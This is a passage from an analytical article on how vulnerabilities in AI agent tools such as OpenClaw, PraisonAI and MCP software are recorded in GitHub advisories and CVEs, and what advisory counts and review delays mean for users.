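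This weakens the maintainers' plan to publish everything on the same day. An attacker can read the fix and the GHSA immediately, while users who rely on Dependabot may hear about the flaw six weeks later. GitHub says it reviews critical issues first, but Segal and colleagues found that reviews in 2026 roughly followed the order of publication. The maintainers should also announce the flaw in their release notes so users don't have to wait for an alert.

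An earlier study by much the same team helps explain how the wait could grow so quickly. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026), Segal, Segal and colleagues model the review as a queue. Advisories arrive at an average of λ a day, and the reviewers can handle μ₁ a day. A share p of the advisories come through the NVD first, which adds an average delay of 1/μ₂. The expected time T from a fix to GitHub's review is then:

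T = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + p/μ₂

As arrivals approach the reviewers' capacity, the first term grows without limit, so a modest rise in reports can cause a very long wait. With values fitted to data up to August 2025, the model gives an average wait of 129 days, which falls to about 67 days if the share of reports coming through the NVD drops from 47% to 10%.

The exact numbers are unreliable because the fitted queue includes delays unrelated to GitHub, such as a maintainer taking two months to write an advisory. But the queue's general behaviour matches what happened in 2026. Private reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories that month, more than five times its usual output, and still couldn't keep up.

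### Why the 8% figure misleads

The earlier study covered 288,604 advisories in GitHub's database as of 21 August 2025. GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of them (8.2%), which can make it seem that GitHub ignores most flaws in open-source software.

All 265,041 unreviewed advisories came from the NVD, which covers software of every kind. GitHub says its curators have already looked at most of them and found that they don't affect any package it supports. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) cites the 8% figure without this explanation, along with a 2024 estimate that clearing the unreviewed advisories would take about 95 years, although most of them probably never needed clearing.

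The 8% figure also doesn't cover repository advisories still waiting for GitHub's review, which matter most to users of a new agent tool. A repository advisory apparently enters GitHub's database only when GitHub reviews it, which would explain why none of the unreviewed advisories there came from repositories. Until then, it isn't counted in the 92% that are unreviewed, and a search of the database won't find it.

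Projects that publish their own advisories are probably more careful than average. Segal and colleagues found a security policy in 69% of the repositories with at least one such advisory, compared with 40% of the others in the database.

### OpenClaw's missing CVEs

OpenClaw published more than 200 GitHub Security Advisories in about three weeks in early 2026. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and is also a CVE Numbering Authority, listed 170 that had no CVE. It said customers had been asking about them.

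In a working group of the CVE programme, VulnCheck called "dibs" on all 170. A CNA calls dibs to signal informally that it intends to examine a flaw and may assign a CVE, so that others don't duplicate the work. VulnCheck had already contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks."

MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE programme, objected that dibs applies to a particular vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria. It said a CNA can't use dibs to claim a supplier just because that supplier has published many advisories. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format, and the request was closed.

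Despite the dispute, VulnCheck assigned CVEs to OpenClaw flaws one at a time. It published one on 5 March, and GCVE lists another from 12 June. By 23 September, GitHub's reviewed database contained 629 OpenClaw advisories, more than for any other project.

OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, so a search under one name can miss records filed under another. Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer, built a public tracker that follows the name changes and compares OpenClaw's GHSAs with the CVE list every hour. He later added the fixed versions to the tracker because people were mistaking the number of advisories for the number of unpatched flaws.

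### Is a CVE still necessary?

Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at the response centre CIRCL, asked why anyone needs a CVE for a flaw that already has a documented, public GHSA. He would treat all good sources as equals. Leonardo Lanzi of GARR-CERT, another response team, added that a single central catalogue is a single point of failure.

Josh Bressers, then at the security company Anchore and now at VulnCheck, thought MITRE was being "overly pedantic" when somebody had offered to do the work. He agrees that identifiers other than CVEs may be the future, and says the more mature security teams already use them. But many organisations still disregard any flaw without a CVE, which he calls "an annoying reality".

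The two sides mostly disagree about how scanners should work, but a maintainer has to deal with the current ones. A GHSA alone is enough for a developer whose GitHub project lists the tool as a dependency, because Dependabot can send an alert without a CVE. It is much less useful for someone who runs the tool as an application, as most OpenClaw users do, because Dependabot checks code repositories, not the software installed on people's computers. A company's scanner may check installed software, but it will probably look for CVEs.

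A small project can request a CVE for free in a few minutes. GitHub granted between 91% and 94% of requests throughout the surge.

### Python advisories in early 2026

The best figures on AI tools come from Costa's set of 1,352 reviewed Python advisories. The share that concerned AI tools rose from 16% in January 2026 to 34% in June. The burst of PraisonAI advisories doesn't fully explain the increase, because without them the monthly number of AI tool advisories still rose from 16 to 47, spread over 20 projects.

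Of the AI advisories, 71% were rated high or critical, compared with 45% of the rest. Costa's employer, Safety, sells vulnerability data, so these results are worth checking against other sources.

The total is plausible. Segal and colleagues report that GitHub reviewed at least 1,366 advisories a month from March 2026, so Python's share in the first half of the year was under a quarter, compared with 17% in 2025. The severity figures fit even better. About 52% of the advisories in Costa's two groups combined were high or critical, and Segal and colleagues found 50% in a comparison group of 13,199 advisories of all kinds, weighted towards 2026. The types of flaw can also be roughly checked against that comparison group.

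| Type of flaw | AI tools for Python (Costa) | Comparison group (Segal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 12% | 7.4% |
| Missing authorisation | 12% | 5.4% |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | 9% | 5.4% |
| Missing authentication | 8% | 1.8% |
| Code injection | 8% | 3.5% |

All five types are more common in AI tools, and missing authentication is more than four times as common. This supports Costa's view that AI tools often fail at deciding who may do what. However, about a third of the AI advisories came from PraisonAI, so that one project has a large effect on the percentages.

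Costa's finding on CVEs is the one that most directly helps sell Safety's product. Of the 347 AI advisories, 69 (20%) had no CVE, compared with 98 of the other 1,005 (10%). The gap would be too large to be chance if the advisories were independent, but they aren't, because 120 of the AI advisories come from one project, PraisonAI. If AI advisories from other projects lacked CVEs at the ordinary 10% rate, 47 PraisonAI advisories without CVEs would explain the whole gap. Timing may also matter, because AI advisories were most common in June, and GitHub was taking weeks to assign a CVE by then. Some of the 69 may have received one since.

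A search limited to CVEs still seems to miss some reviewed advisories. Costa puts the share missed at 12% for Python. In the comparison group, at least 82% of advisories had a CVE, since that many had an exploit-prediction score, which only CVEs receive.

### The 24 MCP vulnerabilities

The number of flaws found in MCP software depends heavily on how researchers search for them. For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, for example, researchers at Visa and Palo Alto Networks searched CVE database records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". They found 119 records and had 108 after removing duplicates and invalid entries.

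The researchers then dropped 72 records that used "MCP" in another sense, such as chip packaging or industrial control systems. They also dropped eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four that were incomplete or unconfirmed. Of the remaining 24 vulnerabilities, eleven were in servers, eight in clients and five in development kits. The researchers rated 21 of the 24 as critical or high severity. Poor input checking contributed to 18 of the 24.

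The filtering was careful, and a second look at 30 of the excluded records supported it. But the search could find only flaws with a CVE record that contained one of the two search terms. The dataset lacks two MCP flaws that the paper cites, one in the official MCP Inspector and one in the connector mcp-remote. The automated scan by Sun and colleagues alone produced 67 CVEs for MCP servers, almost three times as many as the whole dataset contains.

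The 24 are therefore useful examples of what goes wrong, but a poor guide to how often it does. The share rated critical or high, 87.5%, may also be inflated, since people are more likely to request a CVE for a serious flaw.

The dates are also poor evidence of a trend. Fourteen of the 24 are dated January 2025, mostly because the sources gave only a year and the researchers' software filled in the first of January. Inaccurate dates are a wider problem in CVE data. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that the old system responsible for the inaccurate timestamps is one MITRE plans to retire in 2027.

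### Advisory counts and attention

An advisory count, like a CVE count, partly reflects how hard people have looked for flaws. OpenClaw had serious ones, but it was also the most-starred project on GitHub, and its maintainers published what people reported.

Severity ratings help a little to distinguish how dangerous a project's flaws are from how much attention researchers give it. Costa compares PraisonAI with aiohttp and pypdf, two mature Python libraries that researchers examine constantly. Aiohttp had 29 advisories, of which only 3% were rated high or critical, and pypdf had 26, none of which were.

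Counts can also include flaws that don't exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs had still reached the NVD.

Bressers attributes most of the 2026 surge in recorded flaws to AI-driven searching. But according to Cornelißen, VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Since the total has doubled, a steady share means roughly twice as many exploited flaws, so the extra searching is finding real dangers as well as trivial bugs.

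A tool may have no advisories only because nobody has examined it, and this may be true of the 12 AI projects that had no CVEs. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all small agent tools have a serious flaw, outsiders have examined one tool in 20, and examining a flawed tool leads to an advisory 80% of the time. A tool with no advisories then has a 49% chance of a serious flaw, barely below the 50% for all tools, so the lack of advisories should give a user little reassurance. If the user also knows that outsiders have examined the tool, the chance falls to 17%.

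A user who finds no advisories should therefore look for signs of a security review. The user can also check the project's own security page, which may list an advisory that GitHub has not yet processed, and repeat the search under any earlier project names.
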